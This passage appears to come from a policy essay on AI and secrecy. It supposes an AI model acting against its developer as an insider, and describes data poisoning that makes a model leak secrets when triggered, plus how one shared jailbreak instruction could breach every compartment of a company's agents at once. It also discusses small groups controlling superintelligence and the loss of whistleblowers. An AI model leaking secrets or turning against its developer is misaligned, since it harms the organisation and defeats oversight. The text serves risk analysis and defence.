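A company's internal AI systems could also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant might show information from one compartment to someone in another, or that an attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that it sends secrets out when triggered. Their level 4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that acts against its developer as a kind of insider, but leave defences specific to this danger for a later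 draft.

The leak model doesn't work well for AI agents because it assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so a 1% chance that an attacker finds an instruction that makes the model reveal secrets is a 1% chance that the instruction works on every copy. A company with 10,000 agents could put them in separate compartments and still lose the contents of all the compartments at once. Using several different models would reduce this risk, but it would give the company more sets of weights to guard.

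A very small group would also create a political danger. Scher and colleagues fear that a private superintelligence project could leave one to ten people in control. The company would no longer need the employees who might object or report wrongdoing. If each person who knew about serious wrongdoing had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, at least one of 5,000 people would almost certainly do so, but with 100 people the chance would be only about 10%. Scher suggests stationing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Auditors could replace some of the lost scrutiny, but each would be another person who could leak the secrets.
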